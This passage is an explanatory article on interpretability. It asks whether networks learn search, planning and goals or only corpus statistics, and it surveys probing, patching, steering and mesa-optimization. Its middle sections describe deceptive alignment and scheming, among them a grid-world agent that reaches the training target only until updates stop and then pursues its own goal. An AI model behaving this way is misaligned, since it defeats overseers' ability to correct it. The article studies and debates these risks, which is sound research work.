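# Telling Corpus Statistics from Search, Planning and Goals Inside Neural Networks

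## What is to be told apart, and the tools for looking

Interpretability is the study of the computation inside trained neural networks. These networks are full of orderly structure, and it is often hard to tell what kind. Some of it mirrors regularities in the training data, while some may carry out search, planning or the pursuit of a goal.

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completed the couplet with a line about hunger that ends in "rabbit". The model may have chosen "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of that line, and picked the words in between to lead there. Or it may have had no plan. Texts that mention carrots often mention rabbits, so a model that writes one likely word after another could reach the end of the line with "rabbit" as the most likely word that rhymes. *What's the plan?* (2026), a comparison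 of many language models, notes that limited planning ability is enough for passable rhyme and rhythm, and that older poetry generators managed it with fairly simple tools. Because the couplet looks the same either way, experimenters have looked inside several models for a plan, and their findings differ from model to model.

### How training puts structure into a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a given input. The operations are arranged in layers, and each layer uses the previous layer's activations to compute new ones.

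Most language models are transformers, a design in which every token (a word or a piece of a word) has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes each layer as adding the outputs of an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to the old list to get the new one. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP then transforms the information at a single position. Because each component only adds to the stream, a pattern that an early layer writes can persist to the end of the network even if no later component uses it.

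Language models are usually trained to predict the next token. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ). Training then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this across an enormous amount of text. To generate text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process.

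A network trained to predict the next token also computes features that don't help with that prediction. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why by splitting the training signal that shapes the activations at a given position into three parts. Direct learning comes from predicting the next token. Pre-caching comes from later predictions. Because attention lets later positions draw on earlier ones, training on an error at a later position can change what the network computes at an earlier one. Circuit sharing is a side effect of using the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps in one place also appears where it is useless.

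Rofin and colleagues tested this on small transformers with an artificial task. The first half of each sequence was random, and the second half repeated whichever tokens had most often followed the token "A" in the first half. Knowing that the preceding token was an "A" does not help predict the next token in the random half, but the model needs that information for the second half. When the researchers blocked the training signal from later positions, their two-layer models could not learn the task. So next-token training can reward preparation for later tokens, though the experiment does not show how much this happens in ordinary language. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) contrasts pre-caching with "breadcrumbs", information computed for the present token that also happens to be useful later. Breadcrumbs seemed to account for most of what small models such as GPT-2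 do, while pre-caching mattered more in larger ones.

A reinforcement learning agent learns from reward rather than by imitating text. It acts in an environment, such as a game, and training makes the actions that led to reward more probable. A "model-free" agent has no separate component for predicting how the environment will respond. If such an agent plans, it has learned to do so within its ordinary layers.

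### Three kinds of structure

The simplest possibility is an unused pattern, which a researcher can find in the activations but which the network's later computations do not use. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes "features of the activations", which help describe the statistics of the activations, from "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. Unused patterns are features of the activations only.

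Other patterns do affect the output, and they contain a summary of regularities in the data. We call these used summaries. In a language model, the regularities are corpus statistics, such as how often two words occur near each other or which word tends to follow which. For example, a model can reasonably guess that "is" comes after "The capital of Texas" without having worked out which city comes next. Used summaries can be far more elaborate. A chess network that recognizes the geometry of a knight fork, and plays the fork because forks tend to win material, has a good summary of many games.

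Selection by outcome is different in kind because the network represents what would happen, or a result it is to reach, and its current output depends on that representation. A model that writes "starving" because it plans to write "rabbit" later would be an example.

Selection by outcome is also learned from data, through the same adjustment of weights that produces the other two kinds of structure. The objection that a model "only learned statistics" therefore doesn't rule out planning, because the model might have learned a planning procedure from those statistics. Selection by outcome can also rely on used summaries. A player who compares two lines of play still has to judge the position at the end of each, and may do so by learned pattern recognition. The two can also compete within one network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned priors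 override the result of look-ahead.

The boundary may well be gradual. A network could represent one future step or ten, compare two candidates or hundreds, and do so only on some inputs. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) explicitly do not claim that their network looks ahead in every position. They picked difficult puzzles because simple rules probably fail on them. Asking which outcomes a network represents, and on which inputs they affect its choice, is usually more informative than asking whether it is a planner.

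### Search, planning and goals in a maze

Picture a mouse in a maze with one exit, and three networks that could steer it.

One network has memorized a route. It replays left, left, up, right without using the exit's position. Another follows a rule of turning towards the exit, so it goes right if the exit lies to the right and the way is open. This is a heuristic, a learned rule that maps a recognized situation to an output without comparing alternatives. A third network traces several routes internally, checks which of them reach the exit, and takes the first step of the shortest. This is search, which means generating several candidates and selecting among them by some criterion. It is also planning, because the present step depends on a represented future outcome.

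Look-ahead requires less than search because it doesn't have to involve comparing options. A network would be looking ahead if it traced a single corridor internally, found that it led out, and entered it. Search can also have nothing to do with the future, as when someone tries several words against a crossword clue and keeps the best fit.

Some definitions of planning are stricter than others. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require an agent to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by them when it acts. For language models, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require an internal representation of a later token that both causes the model to produce that token (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it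 (backward planning). Given "Someone who handles financial records is …", a model meets both conditions if its representation of "accountant" causes it to produce "an" and then "accountant". It need not evaluate any other profession, so by this definition a model can plan without searching.

A goal, finally, is a represented outcome or criterion towards which the rest of the computation works. The natural test is retargeting, which means changing only the represented goal and checking whether the behaviour shifts towards the new one. The network that memorized a route has no represented goal to change. The route-comparing network should find its way to any exit written into it. The rule-following network also represents where the exit is, so editing that representation will redirect the mouse, but the mouse will then walk into the first dead end that points towards the new exit. Successful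 retargeting therefore shows that a network represents a target and acts on it, but not how much planning is involved. A network that runs its own search by its own criterion is called a mesa-optimizer, and whether ordinary training would produce one is disputed.

### Where the training data give no guidance

All three networks reach the exit in familiar mazes, but they behave differently when a corridor is blocked. The network that memorized a route runs into the new wall, the one that follows a rule may enter a dead end, and the one that compares routes finds a way round. The distinction matters in practice because a summary of past data is reliable roughly as far as new situations resemble the old ones, while selection by outcome can produce competent behaviour in situations the data never covered. If the criterion for selection is wrong, though, the network that compares routes will reach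 the wrong place more efficiently than the other two.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Training does not correct this error because going to the corner earns full reward during training. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which also uses a cheese maze, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed this kind of test in 2019. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives a second case, in which agents collect apples and also shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered that situation during training, and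 it behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on the full 200 steps.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a cheese-seeking network trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 region. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. They could predict which with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as the distance between the cheese and the square where the two paths split. Always guessing "cheese" would have been 71.4% accurate. The improvement is useful but modest, and it doesn't show how the network chooses its moves. A network that goes to the corner may represent the corner as a destination, or it may just tend to move up and right. More generally, Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give the same output for every input and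 still compute it in radically different ways.

### Five tools and the claims they support

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's activations. For the maze, one would record the activations in thousands of positions, label each position with the direction the mouse later took, and train the probe to predict the label. Most probes are linear, meaning they only take a weighted sum of the activations, which leaves them little capacity to compute the answer themselves. Bush and colleagues also train the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board. If that probe does much worse, the network has computed something that the probe could not compute from the picture alone. A successful probe supports the claim that the information is present, but it does not show that the network uses the information or that it plans. Hanna and Ameisen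 give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, though the task requires no planning.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in particular activations. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes, for instance in the probability of the correct answer. The choice of inputs determines what the test can reveal. Jenner and colleagues paired each chess position with a slightly altered version that changed the strong network's preferred move but barely affected a weaker network. In the maze network, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) that seemed to track the cheese, and replaced them with the same channels from other mazes. Over 200 mazes, this changed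 the most probable move at the point where the paths diverge in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Such a result supports the claim that the output depends on the information in those activations for the inputs tested, but it doesn't show whether a heuristic or a search uses that information.

Steering changes activations by hand. The researcher adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations h, and the computation continues from h + αv. A common way to obtain v is to average the activations over examples with some property and subtract the average over examples without it. *What's the plan?* used steering to change the rhyme a model produced. Mini and colleagues made an even smaller edit. They set one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value, and the mouse often went to the matching part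 of the maze instead of the cheese. Steering shows that a direction in the activations can push behaviour a certain way. It is weaker evidence about what the network does without intervention, because a large push may work through pathways that normal inputs hardly use.

Unlike the tools described so far, a sparse autoencoder does not need a hypothesis about what to look for. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, often several times larger than the number of activations. Its training minimizes reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, which keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The result is a description of the activations and a list of candidate features for patching or steering. The procedure does not guarantee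 that the model uses these features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that dictionaries from trained and random networks get similar scores on the usual automated measures.

A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse dictionary to imitate a step of the computation. It predicts one MLP's output from that MLP's input, so its features describe what the layer does to the information passing through it. Researchers can link the features of successive layers into a circuit, a diagram of which features raise or lower which others. In Hanna and Ameisen's circuit for the sentence about financial records, features for "accountant" feed into features that promote "an". Such a diagram supports a claim about mechanism for one particular input, but the transcoders only approximate the layers they replace, and the links are exact only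 while the model's attention patterns stay fixed. Hanna and Ameisen therefore also set the "accountant" features to zero, and the model became less likely to write "an".

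## Why training might produce an internal optimizer, and why it might not

Probes and patching can only find what training has put into a network, so it helps to ask what that is likely to be. The best-known argument that training might produce an internal optimizer comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

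Training fits this definition because gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, searches through possible weight settings by making many small changes that each reduce the error. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimizer and the quantity it optimizes the base objective. If the resulting network also runs a search whenever someone uses it, the network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion by which it selects is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce outputs that scored well on the base objective during training, rather than one a programmer wrote.

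The definition concerns a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. An observer can infer an objective from any object's behaviour, which Hubinger and colleagues call its behavioural objective, but the bottle cap's is just "behave like a bottle cap". Determining whether a network that wins games is a mesa-optimizer therefore requires examining its internals. Hubinger and colleagues expected this to be hard because interpretability was limited and nobody had a general, precise definition of "optimizer".

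The definition leaves some cases unclear. According to *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, one could say an attention layer performs search, since it scans many inputs and reweights them. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier, which narrows an enormous range of possible pictures down to one label, though hardly anyone who worries about mesa-optimizers has image classifiers in mind. A program that tries out lines of play and keeps the best clearly fits the definition, but much of what a researcher might find in a trained network would be harder to classify.

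### The case for learned search

Hubinger and colleagues argue first from variety. They measure selection in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has a total of P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the network's responses to particular situations, or on building a network that does x bits of selection for itself each time it runs, which costs f(x). If there are N situations, and each needs a completely different response, the selection that goes into each one is

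(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Tuning must be divided among all N situations, but a search procedure can be applied in full to whichever one comes up. An extra bit of search adds a full bit in every situation and takes away only f′(x)/N bits of tuning from each, so more search raises the total as long as f′(x) is less than N. As an invented example, let P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². With 100 situations, tuning alone supplies 100 bits to each. If the network does 50 bits of search, that uses up 2,500 of the 10,000 bits and leaves 75 bits of tuning per situation, for a total of 125. With only two situations, the best amount of search is one bit, which raises the total per situation from 5,000 to 5,000.5.

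Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a completely different response. Chess has an astronomical number of positions, but a network that recognizes a knight fork can use that knowledge in many of them. The more the situations have in common, the smaller the effective N, and the better heuristics do. The model provides a reasonable argument that variety favours search, but it doesn't show how much variety is enough.

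A second argument is that a search procedure can be shorter to describe than the solutions it finds. For example, a procedure for solving any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long enough maze. If training is biased toward networks with short descriptions, it might therefore produce a general maze solver even when the training data contain only one maze. There is some reason to think training has such a bias, since neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data even when nobody adds a penalty for complexity. But functions that are simple in this sense may not be short to write as programs, and much of the later dispute is about whether they are.

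Hard problems may also lead a network to learn search. When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, the best programs for chess, Go and shogi combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written algorithm that explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. They thought that a network without this algorithm would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* points out that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, still reaches an Elo rating of 3055 with its tree search switched off. Either very good heuristics can achieve more than Hubinger and colleagues supposed, or the network itself does some of the looking ahead.

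Their last argument applies most directly to language models, because people wrote the training text and people plan. Predicting what a person will do or write next may require a computation that resembles the person's own deliberation, and a network that has learned to model planning could reuse that computation to plan.

### Conditions that work against it

Some tasks do not need search. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so gradient descent does not favor anything more elaborate. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training many narrow systems instead of one general system would make mesa-optimizers less likely for the same reason. Building a search algorithm into the system by hand should also make them less likely, since learning another one would then improve the network's performance less.

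Search also takes time to run. In 2019, developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this generally favoured doing the work during training, leaving the finished network with a collection of well-tuned heuristics. They expected a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them. A fixed number of layers acts somewhat like a penalty on running time, because it limits how many steps the network can compute. This limit is looser if the network can store intermediate results and return to them.

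Training may fail to produce a search procedure even when one would be very useful. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, and as a rule each step has to improve performance. A component that proposes moves is of little use without one that evaluates them, and the reverse is also true. If most of a search algorithm must be in place before it helps at all, gradient descent may never assemble it. Larger networks ease this problem somewhat because they can represent more algorithms, which gives gradient descent more routes to one that searches.

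### When the mesa-objective and the base objective part ways

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere. Such a mesa-optimizer can fail in the same way as the agent that learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese, earning full reward throughout training but pursuing the wrong goal afterwards.

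More informative training data do not always remove the ambiguity. In one of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends only on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button. But a network that maximizes button presses behaves just like one that maximizes light. Gradient descent adjusts weights according to outputs, so it does not select between them.

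Training may even push somewhat towards the wrong objective. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain directly takes much less computation. Similarly, a mesa-optimizer that pursues a proxy does not have to derive it from the base objective. Limits on running time could therefore make mesa-optimizers rarer but make those that do arise more likely to have the wrong objective.

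In deceptive alignment, the network represents the base objective accurately but does not adopt it. It scores well in training because a low score would lead gradient descent to change its mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a three-by-three grid. The agent runs for five episodes, and training can modify it only after the first two. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the agent's objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. If it goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, its objective survives, and it can go to B in the remaining three episodes.

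Deceptive alignment requires an agent to have an objective that extends beyond the next update of its weights, to model the objective that training selects for, and to expect the threat of modification to end. The grid example assumes all three conditions. It shows that the idea is coherent, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves separate the question of whether the conditions are possible from whether they are likely. This matters for interpretability because a deceptively aligned network and a well-aligned one can behave identically throughout training. A researcher who found a search inside a network would still have to identify the objective that guides it.

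### Heuristics that approximate search

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* sets out the main alternative, which is that current networks use a messy stack of heuristics that contains pieces of search. A chess grandmaster with one second to move works in much the same way. The grandmaster has no time to work through a tree of variations and relies on heuristics instead. Years of slower calculation shaped those heuristics, so the move approximates what a search would have found.

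One argument against an internal optimizer rests on the transformer architecture. A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, and in a transformer it has a fixed number of layers. If a network with n layers could carry out only n steps of tree search, it would probably play a game worse than one that used the same layers for heuristics. Tree search also applies the same operation repeatedly, but a transformer cannot send information back through a layer within a forward pass. To evaluate positions at five successive points in a search, it would have to learn the evaluation separately in five places. Compressed shortcuts that do several steps at once use the network's limited capacity better, even if they fail in unusual cases.

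A transformer could still look ahead, because its residual stream carries information from layer to layer. Early layers could represent a move and later ones could evaluate it. The post therefore treats mesa-optimization as a matter of degree, with a little in GPT-2, more in GPT-3, and no sharp starting point.

A commenter on the post thought the argument about space was weak. Networks can store many features in the same activations, so they may have room for a copy of a general search step in every layer, particularly if that step helps with many tasks. The reply was that copying a layer still seemed less efficient than using the space for something else, but that this was very uncertain. Other commenters mentioned experiments suggesting that attention layers perform steps of gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. If so, transformers can run at least one repeated procedure within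 a single forward pass.

The post makes falsifiable predictions, which is unusual in this debate. One concerns the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable combination of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Dynamic programming solves it by building up from smaller bags. If items can be used more than once, the best value V(c) for a bag of capacity c is the largest vᵢ + V(c − wᵢ) over all items i that fit, where vᵢ and wᵢ are the item's value and weight. The post predicts that a network trained on small knapsack problems will not learn this procedure or its recursive version, but will use heuristics that share some aspects with it. It predicts the same for networks that solve mazes or play chess.

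One commenter expected the opposite whenever the network has more layers than the maximum weight, because each layer could then fill in one more entry of the table. The reply conceded that finding the algorithm would change the post's view "quite a bit". This exchange is one of the more useful in the literature because the two sides predict different results for an experiment that a small laboratory could run.

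Another prediction is that a general language model such as GPT-3 will use different circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, although the same tree search could handle both. A shared circuit would be strong evidence for a general search procedure, but separate circuits would be weaker evidence against one, since a network might learn a separate search for each game. The heuristics view is also hard to refute, because "heuristics with aspects of search" could describe almost anything short of a textbook algorithm.

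### Why a real search might go unrecognized

Textbook search algorithms list candidate solutions and score them. NicholasKees and janus point out that people rarely search like this, and that trained networks may not either. Getting from 2^N candidates to one takes N bits of selection, and well-chosen concepts can supply many of those bits before any candidates are compared. Chess masters, for example, remember a familiar group of pawns as one unit and think in terms of pins and skewers, mostly regardless of where on the board they occur. A network that searched over such concepts might never represent an individual move as a candidate.

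A network might also search over constraints rather than solutions. Before choosing a destination, someone planning a long journey can work out that they will need to book a flight and get to the airport. A chess player can look for threats, because every good plan has to deal with them. A probe trained to find candidate moves could therefore fail even though the network was searching. Compression makes search even harder to detect, because the more a network compresses a representation, the more it looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know the encoding.

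Positive results can mislead too. A probe that seems to detect "king safety" in a chess network may be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which closely correlates with king safety. Interventions have a related problem, because it is unclear how to make a network represent the king as safe without changing many other things that depend on the king's safety.

NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for the search's target. A search that breaks a problem into subproblems needs a different target for each, so the target has to be an input rather than built in. This would make it possible to find the target and change it, which is the retargeting test. But a follow-up post, *Searching for Searching for Search*, concludes that the whole effort may be too conceptually fraught to be worth pursuing.

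### Can counting settle the question?

Some researchers have tried to predict what training will produce without looking inside the networks. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith has described a "counting argument" for expecting "schemers", AIs that behave well in training in order to pursue a different goal later, much like deceptively aligned mesa-optimizers. In this argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them. More schemers than non-schemers therefore fit the training data, so other things being equal, training is more likely to produce a schemer.

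Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. Four-digit addition has 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A network that has learned 992 of the problems could answer the rest in any way, and nearly all of those ways are wrong. Yet networks trained on 992 problems do generalize to new ones, even though networks can represent solutions that don't generalize. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained classifiers that were almost perfect on the training data and close to chance on new data. Their weights were often near those of an ordinarily trained network that classified 98.5% of new examples correctly.

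Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some of them. Training very strongly favours some functions, so counting the functions that fit the data is a poor way to predict which one training will find.

The defenders answered that they had meant to count the networks, or programs, that implement each function, not the functions themselves. One comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a companion essay, makes this point about Hubinger. If a general rule takes up 20 bits of a 100-bit program, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs implement the rule. If a table of memorized answers takes up 90 bits, only 2¹⁰ programs contain it. Counted this way, programs that generalize far outnumber those that memorize, so the parody fails.

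But the counting argument has now become an argument about simplicity. A later reply beneath Belrose and Pope's essay accepts this, calling the two "two sides of the same coin". According to the reply, a program containing the instruction "pursue this goal", with the goal set by arbitrary leftover bits, is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. The reply also grants that deception takes extra computation, which counts against schemers if training favours networks that compute in few steps.

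Belrose and Pope had also objected to simplicity arguments. They doubt that training produces networks that store a goal separately from general machinery for pursuing any goal, because specialized machinery is more efficient. They also doubt that an inner objective would tell us much about behaviour. Their example is a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Generating more plans would turn up ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, rather than schemes against lawyers. One such plan might have staff clean the operating room forever and never operate.

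That example is a useful warning for interpretability, because finding a criterion inside a network does not reveal how the network will act. But it does not support Belrose and Pope's conclusion that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, because a flaw in an argument for schemers is not evidence against them. To support that conclusion, they would have to show that whatever makes networks generalize also makes them unlikely to scheme. They only sketch reasons for thinking so, such as a bias towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change.

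Belrose and other researchers have since measured something close to what the defenders want to count. According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalize well because solutions that generalize occupy far more of the space of possible weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the size of the region around a network in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. They found smaller regions around networks that had overfitted, meaning that they fit their training data but generalized badly. For a small language model with 31 million weights, they estimated the chance that randomly chosen weights would fall in this region as one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

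Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared gradient descent with picking networks at random from those that fit the training data perfectly. They used small image classifiers and 30, 300 or 600 training examples. Gradient descent generalized better, but its advantage generally shrank as the data grew. This result suggests that the architecture accounts for much of the generalization once there are enough data, and it gives some support to counting weight settings instead of functions. Neither study measured how much of the space is occupied by networks that search, or by networks with one goal rather than another, and nobody knows how to measure that for a large model.

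The dispute has continued without that measurement. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, restates the objection with a puzzle from geometry. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random chord of the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. The probability is undefined until one specifies how to pick the chord, and for AI the corresponding procedure is training.

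A defender of the counting argument replied in the comments that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of the possibilities under almost any plausible procedure, unless someone deliberately built them in. The reply was that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs all the time. The post's author still accepted that counting provides some evidence, which is more than Belrose and Pope allow.

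The argument that many goals perform well in training came up again in the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply by sceptics, objects that the book relies on an analogy with evolution and offers no theory that data could refute. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cited a case from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to go right instead of collecting the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. Such small agents are far too simple to scheme, so the case shows only that an ordinary mismatch can be easy to correct. Among those who remain worried, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff,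 concedes that most current language models are "pretty well aligned".

Whether networks learn to search depends mainly on what training favours. If it favours short descriptions, the compression argument holds and learned search is likely on hard and varied tasks. Heuristics are more likely if it favours functions that take few steps to compute. Training probably favours both to some degree, and theory has not established the balance.

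### Recurrence and written reasoning

The limited-depth argument applies to a single forward pass of a network without loops. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* acknowledges this limit and says the argument would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence. A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly and carries its activations forward, so it needs to learn an evaluation step only once to use it many times. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, presents a recurrent network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban as a model organism for studying mesa-optimizers.

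Transformers get some of the same benefit from generating text. Each new token starts another pass through the same layers, and the model can read everything it has written so far. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers can perform up to a million layer-steps in sequence, which is ample for proposing an idea, testing it, abandoning it and trying another. Writing out reasoning therefore largely removes both obstacles, the fixed depth and the lack of a reusable module.

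Within a transformer language model, information only moves up through the layers, even when attention brings it from an earlier position. It can return to the bottom layer only through a token the model writes, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys less than 17 bits. A search much longer than one forward pass therefore has to leave part of its state in the text, where people can read it, although the words need not reveal everything the network computed in between. The view that networks rely on messy heuristics could be right about each forward pass even if the model as a whole carries out a long search through the text it writes.

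### What each view predicts inside a network

If a network is a mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, a researcher should be able to find representations of several options, a computation that scores them, and an objective that the scoring depends on. Raising the internal score of a losing option should make the network choose it. Changing the objective should redirect the whole computation, even in situations unlike those in training, and the network should use the same machinery for many kinds of problem. Researchers are most likely to find all this in recurrent networks and in networks trained on varied tasks with many branching possibilities.

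If the messy-heuristics view is right, researchers will find many overlapping patterns, each applying to a limited range of situations. Some may involve looking a move or two ahead, and others no lookahead at all. A model will use separate circuits for chess and Go, and larger models will contain more fragments of search but no single component that performs it. Belrose and Pope's doubts about goal slots suggest that editing an apparent goal will change behaviour in some contexts but not others.

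A result such as "the network represents a move two steps ahead" fits both the search and heuristics accounts. A knapsack network whose successive layers filled in successive entries of the dynamic programming table would be much harder to explain with heuristics. Poor performance in strange situations is weaker evidence against search than it seems, because a search over compressed concepts also does worse when those concepts don't apply. Chess masters certainly search, yet they lose their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random.

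## How word statistics alone shape a model's representations

Word statistics alone can produce elaborate geometry inside a network, including patterns that once looked like evidence that language models build an inner model of the world. Researchers therefore need to know what these statistics can produce before they attribute a structure to search or planning.

Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. The activations for the twelve month names fall in calendar order, with December next to January, when plotted along the two directions in which they differ most. Historical years lie on a smooth curve. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical figures, from the activations of Meta's Llama-2 language models. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz,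 2026) recounts that Gurnee and Tegmark called their findings "the basic ingredients of a world model" and concluded that the models had learned more than superficial statistics.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces all these patterns to how often pairs of words appear near each other.

### From word counts to coordinates

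The theory concerns word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, built only from counts of how often words occur near each other. It has no layers and does not process sentences, so any geometry in it must come from those counts.

Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j together within a short stretch of text, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalized co-occurrence matrix M* measures how far each pair departs from this:

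M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

A pair of words scores 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they occur together three times that often, and −2 if they never do. For weak associations, the score is close to log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), the pointwise mutual information of the two words.

Embedding methods such as word2vec choose vectors whose inner products match the entries of M* as closely as possible. With tens of thousands of words and far fewer dimensions, they cannot match every entry, so they keep the strongest patterns in the matrix, which are its top eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one for each word, and multiplying the list by M* scales every number by the same factor, the eigenvalue. Each top eigenvector becomes one axis of the embedding, and a word's coordinate on that axis is its number in the eigenvector times the square root of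 the eigenvalue's size. Predicting the shape of an embedding therefore requires finding the eigenvectors of a table of word counts.

### Why the months form a circle

For most words this requires a computer, but the months are easier because how strongly two months are associated depends almost entirely on the time between them. March and May, for example, are about as closely linked as October and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and show that it describes the counts in Wikipedia well. Under this symmetry, each row in the part of M* that covers the months is the row above it shifted by one place.

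This is enough to find the eigenvectors. Write C(d) for the association between two months a distance d apart, and give the month at position x the number cos(kx). Multiplying by the matrix replaces that number with a weighted sum over all the months, where the month at distance d has weight C(d). The month d ahead and the month d behind have the same weight, and their numbers add up to

cos(k(x + d)) + cos(k(x − d)) = 2 cos(kd) cos(kx).

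Each pair contributes a multiple of cos(kx), so the whole sum is a multiple of cos(kx). The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector, as long as a whole number of cycles fits into the year. By the same argument, sin(kx) is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Each frequency therefore gives two axes of equal size, one for the cosine of an angle and one for its sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.

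How large each circle is depends on how quickly the association fades. In Wikipedia it fades roughly exponentially with the time between the months. If the year runs from x = −1 to x = 1, the association falls in proportion to exp(−d/σ), with extra terms because April is close to the next January as well as the last one. For many equally spaced words, the wave that completes n cycles a year then has amplitude

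aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

apart from a constant that is the same for every wave.

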